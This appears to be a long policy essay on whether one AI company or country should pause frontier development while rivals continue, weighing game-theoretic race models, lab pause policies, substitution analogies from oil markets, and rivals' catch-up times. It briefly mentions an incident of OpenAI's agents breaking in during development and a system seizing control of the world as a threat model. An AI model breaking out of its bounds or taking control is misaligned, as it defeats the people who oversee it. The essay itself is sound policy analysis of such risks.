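Pace has two analogies besides the Mexican militias. One is about TwitBook, a social network so addictive that it is killing its users and may cause extinction. Some people respond by building FaceSpace, which is just as deadly, and promise to make it safe once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether to join FaceSpace or condemn both.

In the other, the fictional country of Badistan is building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and seize power. Thirdistan races to get the same ability first, so it can take power itself and then disarm Badistan. Pace asks whether another country, which has already disrupted Badistan's plan, should reward Thirdistan or punish it.

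The nuclear example is less of a problem for Alexander than Pace suggests, because somebody has already stopped the worse side. He could consistently want a government to stop every AI company while doubting that one company should quit when nobody can stop the others. FaceSpace is a harder case for him because TwitBook is still running. Whether anyone should join FaceSpace depends on how likely its makers are to fix it before it kills its users, and on whether a second deadly network makes things worse in the meantime.

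### Whether it is an arms race

A company has less reason to race if winning isn't worth much. Grace has argued since 2022 that AI may not be an arms race, and that people hold on to the idea of a race more than the facts justify.

She compares three simple games. In each, two players choose whether to build, and building costs one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so both players lose ten units. The third game has a 50% chance of that disaster and otherwise works like the arms race. Her rules give one player these expected payoffs:

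| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever your rival does, you do better by building in the arms race and by staying out in the suicide race. In the third game, you do better by copying your rival. If it stays out, you get 0 by staying out and −1 by building. If it builds, you get −10 by staying out and −6 by building.

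The same payoffs can be used with other chances of disaster, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which beats staying out only if *p* is below 45%. If your rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p*, which beats the −10 from staying out as long as *p* is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, your best choice depends on what you expect your rival to do. Two players who would both rather stay out can end up racing because each expects the other to build.

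Grace made the numbers up and points out that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead of ten, building alone would be worthwhile only if *p* was below about 8%. The 90% threshold wouldn't change, because a second builder doesn't make disaster more likely in this game. So a player who is sure that the rival will build should usually build as well. The game undermines the assumption that everyone must race, but it doesn't support stopping whatever rivals do.

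A more detailed model by Grace comes closer to supporting that. Two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each player's safety work partly protects the other. In one example, an unaligned system has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is somewhat more likely than you to waste a good outcome. If you put everything into safety, your chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero.

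In the model, the best choice is to put everything into safety, even though the situation seems to call for racing. Half the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival and gets it halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

The result depends heavily on the rival using your research. Grace acknowledges that it might not, and she says her models probably aren't very good. In the example, moving staff from capabilities to safety is also better than closing the company, because an alignment researcher who quit and did no further research would not produce the safety research that makes losing the race worthwhile.

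Grace added in TIME that it matters how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to finish second and how others respond. She also asked who gains from talk of an arms race. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune do, and such talk makes pursuing their own interests seem necessary.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly in AI companies' own interest, and that their speed doesn't prove it is. She considers it fair to object that the companies say they are racing and act like it. She compares her position to pointing at champions playing aggressive chess and denying that they are at a tournament.

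Rivals' speed still matters to a company's decision, because a rival that is wrong to race may race anyway. Grace accepted this in 2022, taking a more cautious position than Häggström. She wrote that doing nothing doesn't necessarily make sense if you know your opponent is mistaken and racing, but that in theory it seems a good strategy when combined with communication.

She also doubts that economic pressure makes technology unstoppable. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a man who edited babies' genes. These examples show that caution can hold back something valuable. But AI is probably harder to stop than human cloning,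 which had no trillion-dollar companies built on it when countries turned against it.

Grace argues that if only the fear of China pressing ahead keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk. It could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to agree. Bessent gave that fear as his reason for not pausing, so a Chinese offer would test whether that was his real reason.

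## The case for stopping on conditions or for a limited time

A company that isn't sure whether rivals would follow its example could stop for a while and find out. If they followed, it would have started a wider pause. If not, it could resume training with a smaller lead. Supporters of this middle position accept that one company's permanent exit might achieve little, but they reject the conclusion that a company must keep going until everyone has agreed to stop.

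### Irving's trial pause

Geoffrey Irving makes the case for a pause by a single company. As gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records, he worked at several AI labs and at the UK AI Security Institute before becoming chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. The main parts of Irving's proposal are these:

1. The company announces that it has stopped capability research. It can stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments meant to make models more capable.
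2. It defines the pause on its own terms, around the teams and projects it already has. It also offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time and make it fit what they do.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of firing them.
4. It resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause.

A company can adopt its own definition immediately and with little disruption to its other work, whereas a joint definition would take long negotiations. But a company can also choose a definition that barely constrains it. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining leaves its other research running, and Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Stopping every frontier run for longer would postpone them further, but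 the estimate suggests that the length of the delay depends heavily on whether the company also stops its smaller experiments.

Pausing with the staff in place costs the company much less than closing down, because it can keep selling its existing models and restart quickly. Rivals might be suspicious of such a pause, because revenue from those models could fund a larger training run later.

Grace's game with a 50% chance of disaster gives a rough idea of when such a trial is worthwhile. Your payoff is −6 if both players build, 0 if neither does and −10 if only the rival builds. Suppose the rival will build if you do but has a chance *q* of stopping if you pause, and let *d* be your extra loss if you pause and it doesn't stop. Racing gives you −6 and a trial pause gives you (1 − *q*)(−6 − *d*) on average, so the pause is better if *q* is above *d*/(6 + *d*).

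If the company loses one unit from a failed trial, a 14% chance that the rival follows is enough to justify the pause. If it loses four units, which is as bad as letting the rival build alone, the chance must be above 40%. The payoffs are invented, so the percentages mean little in themselves, but the calculation shows that a company can be fairly pessimistic about its rivals and still have reason to pause first, provided that it loses little from a failed trial. The calculation also assumes that the company can tell whether the rival has stopped.

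### Why a conditional promise may be no easier to get

Irving thinks it is too simple to assume that a company would more readily promise to pause if others do than actually pause. The promise does seem easier, because the company doesn't have to act until the others do, and then it doesn't fall behind. But to keep the promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and Irving says companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

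If Anthropic had promised to pause whenever OpenAI did, it would have been unclear whether OpenAI's training pause after the break-in this July counted. OpenAI stopped because of an accident and presumably meant to start again as soon as it could. Anthropic's delay to pretraining raises the same difficulty for OpenAI. The delay is a real, public act of restraint by a leading rival, but if it gains only a few days, OpenAI could reasonably say that it has nothing to match.

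A company asked simply to pause doesn't have to settle any of this before it acts. Its managers can decide based on what they know about their own models. That doesn't make a pause likely, and Irving claims only that the conditional promise isn't strictly easier to obtain.

His own proposal also relies on ambiguous evidence, because the company must eventually judge whether others have followed. But under his proposal the company stays paused while the evidence is unclear, whereas a company that has promised to stop only after its rivals do keeps training. This advantage may not last, because managers who are losing customers will be quick to conclude that nobody is following.

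### A national pause that ends if talks fail

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, proposes a similar sequence for the United States. Lifland starts by disagreeing with Amodei, who seems to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so some agreement with China is probably necessary.

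The United States would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, it would go "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down.

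People sometimes hear any such plan as a proposal to let China win. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, a supporter of a pause explains that both countries would stop training new models and could keep running the ones they have. The opponent replies that China would train faster than ever while America paused. That objection applies to the opening stage of Lifland's sequence, when America has stopped and China hasn't agreed to anything, but not to a joint pause.

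If the talks fail, Lifland's plan is close to Alexander's. Alexander built Plan C partly from the AI Futures Project's plans for a world without a global pause, including the slow resumption that Lifland describes. They differ mainly over when to use the lead. Alexander would save it for the last moment, when researchers could study systems close to superintelligence. Lifland doesn't believe alignment is only a year or two away, even with AI doing much of the research. On that view, a few months of excellent research at the end wouldn't be enough, and the lead is more useful now if it helps to win an agreement that lasts for years.

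But if China kept negotiating while its companies caught up, America would have less lead for the fallback than if it had never paused. A Chinese government that wanted this would avoid looking determined to race, since the Americans are supposed to resume when they see that sign. The sequence would work better if the American government decided in advance how much of its lead it was willing to lose during talks.

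Lifland also supports weaker measures in the meantime. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting periods Amodei wants in law would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. All of these delays are much shorter than the many years he thinks are necessary.

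### Building the brakes

Carlsmith, the Anthropic employee who wrote about capability restraint in March, cares most about having the ability to stop. Carlsmith says people should be "building the brakes" so that they can use them if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic situations humanity survives only by slowing down a lot, and Carlsmith says their plan for those situations amounts to dying.

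He is much less sure that the brakes can work in practice. Frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, so governments have something to control. But they would find it harder to monitor research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, chips that escape the controls can produce more capable AI, and countries that don't trust each other have less reason to believe that a pause is holding.

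Ending the pause safely is another problem. Carlsmith calls a plain halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further development "green-lighting". An international body responsible for green-lighting would have to judge whether a new system was safe, and it might need to see the system's algorithms, which countries and companies would be reluctant to share. The parties could agree on a halt first and leave green-lighting for later, but if some development continued despite the halt, they would soon have to decide how to proceed.

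He also lists ways restraint could leave the world worse off. It could concentrate power over AI in too few hands, give ground to authoritarian governments, or provoke a political backlash. These dangers come mostly from international regimes. A single company's trial pause would avoid concentrating power, though it wouldn't create any way to slow the rest of the industry.

A group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday has since proposed a way to build them. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, describes their plan to stop making chips that can train frontier models and gradually replace the existing ones. The new chips would run approved models efficiently but be of little practical use for training, even if stolen. The group concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible if world leaders would prefer to pause once confident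 that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating in reasonable time. This answers governments whose real objection is that they can't trust each other. It doesn't help with a government that wants to win the race, and it would take too long to help a company deciding whether to start its next training run.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises of this kind. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

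The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the danger. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

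Anthropic moved towards conditions more gradually. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company was to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced this arrangement in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the abandoned commitments include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake and that public goals work better.

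The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but it commits to following them if it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same."

The difference between the two lists is easiest to see for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. It thinks any developer at that point should make a strong argument that, among other things, its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself promises to log and analyse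 its internal AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, work on security and publish the findings for outside review. It could keep these promises without producing the strong argument, and still carry on if its rivals were carrying on.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the safer-company version of the "someone else will build it" argument, now part of a formal policy. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the old commitment because of what it expected rivals to do.

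In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if there were systems for checking compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner." Lawfare took this to mean that a market leader was prepared to stop developing its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same. That reading is generous, because "we expect" is a forecast rather than a promise, and even a slight slowdown would be consistent with the statement.

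### Who decides that the condition is met

Anthropic admits that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and it hasn't proposed any. It says a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Arms-control treaties have solved similar problems, but Anthropic notes that the infrastructure and trust they required took decades to build.

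Until AI has an equivalent, each company judges whether its own conditions are met. OpenAI would decide whether another project was safety-conscious enough to assist, and Anthropic would decide whether it was confident about its rivals. Each would also be deciding whether to give up a great deal of money. Fortune (2026) described a coordinated pause as unlikely, partly because three of the main labs were about to go public.

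OpenAI has said that governments should make the final decision. In a report published the day before Anthropic's June statement, and quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, it argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. A government would be a better judge than a company with a product to sell. But until a government decides, OpenAI still has to choose what to do itself, and a company that pauses its own work doesn't set the pace for anyone else.

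### What a resumed race costs

If a trial pause fails, the company loses some of its lead, and perhaps customers and staff. People who remember a pause that achieved nothing may also be less willing to try again when the danger is greater. This is a reason to pause once rather than often, and to explain beforehand what would count as success.

An industry-wide pause raises other problems. Carlsmith worries that an overhang would leave society less time to adapt when training resumes. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite, that development wouldn't restart. He thinks recent progress depends on self-reinforcing investment, and that if a pause stopped it, only the slow improvement of computer chips would be left to drive progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this worry bizarre and compares it to a person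 on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

Grace seems right that people would probably return to a technology as valuable as its supporters expect, though raising the money might take them years. If wolajacy is right that investors scare so easily, a pause could frighten the whole market and slow even the rivals that didn't join it. That would weaken the premise that others would build the same system at about the same time.

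### When a condition becomes an excuse

Each condition can sound reasonable, but together they prevent anyone from stopping. Anthropic would expect to pause if labs in several countries verifiably did so. OpenAI says governments should set the pace. Bessent says America can't pause because China won't. Even if all three are sincere, the race would continue as it would if they were making excuses. Irving's proposal would break this deadlock because one company would stop before its rivals had agreed to anything.

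Anthropic considered pausing unilaterally and rejected the idea. It wrote in June that a unilateral pause is possible immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in front without starting a wider process of deliberation. That objection is fair to raise against a company that stops and says nothing more, but it applies less well to Irving's version, in which the company publicly invites others to join and resumes work if they refuse.

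Anthropic also may not pause even if its condition is met. In June it wrote that having the option of a pause would be good for the world, and it promised to help build the verification systems that a credible pause requires. In November Amodei, its chief executive, called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible. He may have meant only a long or indefinite halt. If he also meant a shorter one, he could still oppose it after verification systems had made it feasible.

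Outsiders have to judge whether a company means its condition by what it does while the condition is unmet. A company that wanted to pause could publish the test it would apply to its rivals, name somebody else to apply it and set a date for the answer. It could also practise pausing on a small scale. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful partly as practice, and the company adopted it without first requiring its competitors to do the same.

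## How to calculate what one developer's withdrawal changes

Everyone in this dispute needs to estimate how much one developer's withdrawal would raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe. A small model makes it easier to see what that estimate depends on. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

### When only the first builder matters

Suppose all the danger comes from the first sufficiently powerful system anyone builds. Developer A has a chance *s* of building it first, in which case it causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If another developer is first, the probability is *q*, the average of the other developers' risks weighted by their chances of being first. While A stays in the race, the total risk is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

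If A leaves, one of the others will be first. The exit may also buy time, because the first system may arrive later and researchers can use the delay to make it safer. Call the fraction by which this cuts the remaining risk *r*. The total risk is then (1 − *r*)*q*, and subtracting the old total gives the change:

*s*(*q* − *p*) − *rq*

The first term is the effect of giving A's chance of being first to the other developers, which is harmful if they are less careful than A. The second is the benefit of the added time. People who say a careful company must stay in the race are claiming that the harm is larger than the benefit.

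Here is an example with three developers:

| Developer | Chance of being first | Risk of catastrophe if first | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| B | 35% | 15% | 5.25% |
| C | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.75% |

If A leaves and its 40% chance passes to B and C in proportion to their own chances, the total risk rises to 21.25%. A's exit helps only if the added time cuts that risk by more than about 21%.

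The result is sensitive to A's own risk. If that risk were 25% instead of 10%, the total would be 22.75% with A in the race, and A's exit would lower it to 21.25% even if it caused no delay. A would still be safer than C, but B might take A's place.

The result also depends on which developer gets A's chance of being first. If all of it went to B, the total after the exit would be 18.75%, and the added time would have to cut the risk by about 11%. If all of it went to C, the total would be 24.75%, and the added time would have to cut the risk by about 32%.

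The delay needed depends on how quickly people learn to make AI safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which safety improves with time *t* along the curve 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate of learning. An extra delay of *t* therefore cuts the remaining risk by that fraction. If researchers halved the remaining risk every year, a 21% cut would take about four months.

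However, that is the average delay A's exit has to produce, and A would have been first only 40% of the time. In the other cases B or C would have been first, and A's exit might not delay them. If it doesn't, the benefit has to come entirely from the cases in which A would have been first. In those cases, the delay must cut the risk by 53%, making the replacement as safe as A's system would have been. At the same rate of learning, that takes about 13 months.

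*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would take roughly a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped. Even a one-year lead would be slightly too short in this example. A shorter lead might still be enough if A's presence had been speeding up B and C, because A's exit would then delay them in every case.

### When every developer adds danger

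Now suppose all the danger is per-developer risk and the three developers' risks are independent. The world avoids catastrophe only if all three developers avoid it, and the probability of that is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70, or 53.55%. The total risk is therefore 46.45%. If A leaves, the total risk falls to 40.5%.

A is the safest of the three developers, but its exit still removes about six percentage points of risk. The exit added 4.5 points when only the first builder mattered, with the same developers and percentages. Someone who thinks the two models are equally likely to be right should expect the exit to lower the risk by about 0.7 points, even if it gained no time.

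This version makes two assumptions that favour exit. The first is that B and C stay as dangerous as they were. If they took over A's customers and expanded, and their risks rose from 15% to 18% and from 30% to 35%, the total would be 46.7% and the exit would have achieved nothing. The second is that the developers' risks are independent. Developers use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could cause all their systems to fail. In the extreme case, A's and B's systems fail only in circumstances where C's fails too, and the total risk is 30% with or without A.

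Which version applies depends on the danger. A system that seizes control of the world fits the first version, because nobody could then build another. So does a system that gives its owner lasting power over everyone else, which is what people fear when they say a rival country must not build it first. Accidents during development, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, fit the second version, and so would the theft of a developer's model.

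Deliberate misuse doesn't fit either version well. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly guarded, so withdrawing A's well-guarded model does little good if C's is still available. A's exit matters more if A's model is the only one capable of helping.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms. The danger at any moment depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady speed. The firm that is behind adds no danger directly, so its exit removes none. If the leader pauses but keeps its existing AI models running, they remain dangerous until safety research catches up. If it switches them off, the danger falls at once, but only to the level set by its rival's models, and only until the rival advances further.

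### When fewer competitors make a race safer

So far each developer's risk has been a fixed number. But competition may affect how careful developers choose to be, so one developer's exit could change *q* itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an influential model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, so all the danger is first-builder risk.

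When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is low, a team can win by skimping on safety. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

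The effect of removing a team depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Removing a team lowers the danger whenever there is any.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The most capable team always wins, and it chooses more safety the further it is ahead of the second team. With fewer teams the gap between the top two tends to be wider, so removing a team again lowers the danger.
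- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Removing a team lowers the danger if skimping pays well, but can raise it if skill matters more.

The last result is surprising because having fewer rivals gives each team less reason to take risks. But in this case the less capable teams take the most risks, and a weak team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams. This second effect becomes larger than the first as μ rises. If enmity is 1, the formulas imply that going from three teams to two lowers the danger when μ is below about 5.1 and raises it when μ is above that.

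The following table applies the formulas to an enmity of 1. Each entry is the probability of disaster with three teams, then with two.

| What the teams know | Skimping pays well (μ = 1) | Skill matters much more (μ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 67% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Their own capability | 75% → 67% | 3.1% → 3.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 75% → 67% | 22% → 16% |

The crossover comes earlier when enmity (*e*) is lower. If *e* is below one seventh and each team knows only its own capability, losing the third team raises the danger whatever μ is.

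The AI industry probably falls somewhere between the last two rows, because companies can test each other's released models but know much less about unreleased ones. If so, a smaller field would usually be safer, and the exception involves small numbers.

But the model doesn't settle whether a careful company should leave. Its teams draw their capabilities from the same range and follow the same strategy, so the team that leaves is on average no safer than those that stay. In the model, an exit changes the danger only by changing how the remaining teams behave. Applying the finding to developers A, B and C would require adding it to the earlier calculation. If weaker competition led B and C to cut their own risks by 21%, that would offset the loss of A as effectively as the added time would.

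### Newer race models

Economists have published several more race models, either shortly before the companies' calls for pacing or since. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, spreading them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

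In that model, an exit that left A's resources in the hands of B and C would make the race safer, because fewer firms would share the same total. Giving each firm more resources without changing the number of firms always makes AGI arrive sooner. But according to a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, it may also improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster. So it isn't obvious that rivals become more dangerous when they absorb a departing company's resources.

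Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which all of them race even though each expects to lose by achieving AGI. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is the "someone else will build it" argument. In the model, each firm is right to follow it given what the others are doing, but all of them would be better off in a slower race.

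Developers also learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, but can also make them wait so that a rival tries the technology first. If B and C had been learning about safety from A's experience, they would lose that source when A left, and the simple model would have to include a rise in *q* as well as a fall.

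Gan (2026) calculates what one company's restraint achieves when every company adds to the danger, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, which each is more likely to win by finishing early, and each counts only its own share of the danger. At full speed, they put half of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the upper end of a range.

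If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the total risk falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three do so, the risk falls to 6%. One lab acting alone therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that all three could achieve together, which is less than a third but well above zero.

Most of the benefit comes from removing the danger that the lab itself was creating. If its two rivals had not slowed down at all, Gan's formula would give a total risk of about 61%. The other four percentage points of the benefit come from the rivals slowing down somewhat in response, and that part is sensitive to the assumed size of the prize.

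Gan also compares races with different numbers of labs. The risk is 53% with two labs and 75% with three. In this comparison, Gan keeps the industry's total danger at any given speed the same for any number of labs, so the whole difference comes from weaker competition.

These results favour restraint partly because the model leaves out any transfer of resources from the restrained lab to its rivals. Each lab has its own computing power, and the rivals can't hire the restrained lab's engineers, rent its data centres or use its customers' money to grow. The 27% would be lower if such transfers made the other two labs more dangerous.

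Pausing can also have a different effect from leaving. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players, each of which can either race or observe a moratorium. The risk of catastrophe depends only on how safe the winner is. A winner that raced avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, while one that observed the moratorium always avoids it. Observing the moratorium makes a player less likely to win, but it can still win. If both race, the risk is 15%. If one observes the moratorium and its rival then wins 70% of the time, the risk is 10.5%. In the earlier formula, a developer that slows down to be more careful lowers *p* and gives up only part of *s*, whereas one that leaves gives up all of *s*.

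### Partial replacement in the oil market

The "someone else will build it" argument usually assumes that rivals replace everything a developer withholds. Oil producers make a similar claim when they say that another country will replace any barrel they leave in the ground. Economists have studied how much of the withheld oil other producers actually replace.

When a country withholds a barrel, the price of oil rises slightly. Other producers respond by pumping more, and consumers respond by using less. The market balances again when the two responses together add up to the missing barrel. The part that consumers give up is the net cut:

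net cut per unit withheld = |demand elasticity| / (|demand elasticity| + supply elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity describes how readily consumers cut back, and the supply elasticity describes how readily other producers expand. The demand elasticity is negative, so the formula uses its absolute value. If the demand elasticity is −0.3 and the supply elasticity is 0.3, consumption falls by half a barrel for each barrel withheld. If the supply elasticity is 0.6 instead, consumption falls by a third of a barrel.

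Other producers would fully replace a withheld barrel of oil only if consumers ignored price entirely or producers were willing to supply any amount at the existing price. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, call both implausible. They estimate that withholding a barrel prevents 40–50% of the emissions associated with it. They ran 1.53 million simulations with different assumptions about elasticities and emissions, and withholding oil reduced emissions in nearly 99% of them.

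*Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) reached a broadly similar result with a different method. The researchers measured how oil companies responded to 84 changes in production taxes between 2000 and 2019, then modelled an extra royalty of 20 percentage points on oil production. If the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, imposed it alone, increased production elsewhere would offset 47–73% of their production cut. The lower figure assumes a demand elasticity of −0.5 and the higher one −0.2.

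Replacement also grows with time. Ahlvik and colleagues estimate that it rises from 16–37% in the first five years to 58–82% by the end of the century, because higher prices lead other countries to find and develop new fields. An estimate of how much rivals replace is therefore incomplete without a time frame.

The replacement oil may be dirtier or cleaner than the oil withheld. Prest and colleagues calculate the net change in emissions by subtracting the emissions of the withheld barrel and adding those of the oil that replaces it. If others replace half of the barrel, withholding it raises emissions only if their oil is more than twice as dirty. This corresponds to the comparison between *p* and *q*. A company that says its exit would make things worse is right only if its rivals would replace it quickly and are considerably more dangerous, and the less they replace, the more dangerous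 they have to be.

Courts have had to judge the argument too. The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming after concluding that refusing them would not lower national carbon dioxide emissions. A federal appeals court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had left out relevant data, according to Justia's *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). In a passage quoted by E&E News, the court also called the assumption of perfect substitution, that other suppliers would replace all of the coal, "irrational" because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. The court could reject that assumption without deciding how much coal they would replace.

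Other courts have accepted some version of the argument. Environmental Law Australia, which calls it the "Drug Dealers Defence", lists several Australian coal cases in which they did and one in which a judge refused to.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The oil formula always gives a net cut of between zero and one barrel for each barrel withheld, because other producers respond by keeping their output the same or raising it. Rival AI developers might instead slow down. If competition from A had been making B and C hurry, or they had been training on its models' outputs, A's exit would slow them, and the world would lose more progress than A's own. They might also speed up enough to more than replace A's progress. Gan's model allows a response in either direction, depending on how large the commercial prize is compared with what each lab would have without winning it.

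No one else can use a barrel of oil left in the ground either, but when an AI company closes, its rivals can hire its engineers and use its chips.

Quantity also matters less for AI than for oil. Half as much oil does roughly half as much damage, but an AI system can be copied, and one is enough to cause a catastrophe. If only the first builder matters, it makes no sense to say that rivals replace 60% of a superintelligence. The useful questions are whether someone else still builds it, how much later, and how safe it is.

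The comparison with oil works better for selling access to AI. If A stopped serving customers, B and C would need more chips to serve them all. Prices might rise and some customers would go without, as they do with oil. Unless B's and C's services were much more dangerous than A's, any danger that grows with AI use would then fall, though by less than A's market share.

Economists know far less about the elasticities for AI than for oil. Ahlvik and colleagues drew on two decades of tax changes covering nearly all of the world's oil production. Leading AI developers have rarely withdrawn anything for long, so most of the evidence on how fast others would replace it comes from how long rivals have taken to match models already on sale.

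## How quickly rivals replace what one developer or country withholds

The lag between a leading developer and its nearest rival roughly limits how much the leader can delay progress by stopping. If the rival is three months behind and keeps its present pace, it will reach every later level of capability three months after the leader would have. The limit is rough because the rival might slow down with nobody ahead to learn from, or speed up after gaining the leader's former customers.

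### Between the leading companies

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a common measure from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150, on August 7, 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, Google passed that score on November 18 with Gemini 3 Pro, and six days later Anthropic came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5's score with Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies therefore took about three and a half months to catch up with GPT-5. The margins of error are a few points wide, so the exact dates are unreliable, but the leader has kept changing at about this rate. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or roughly one every four months.

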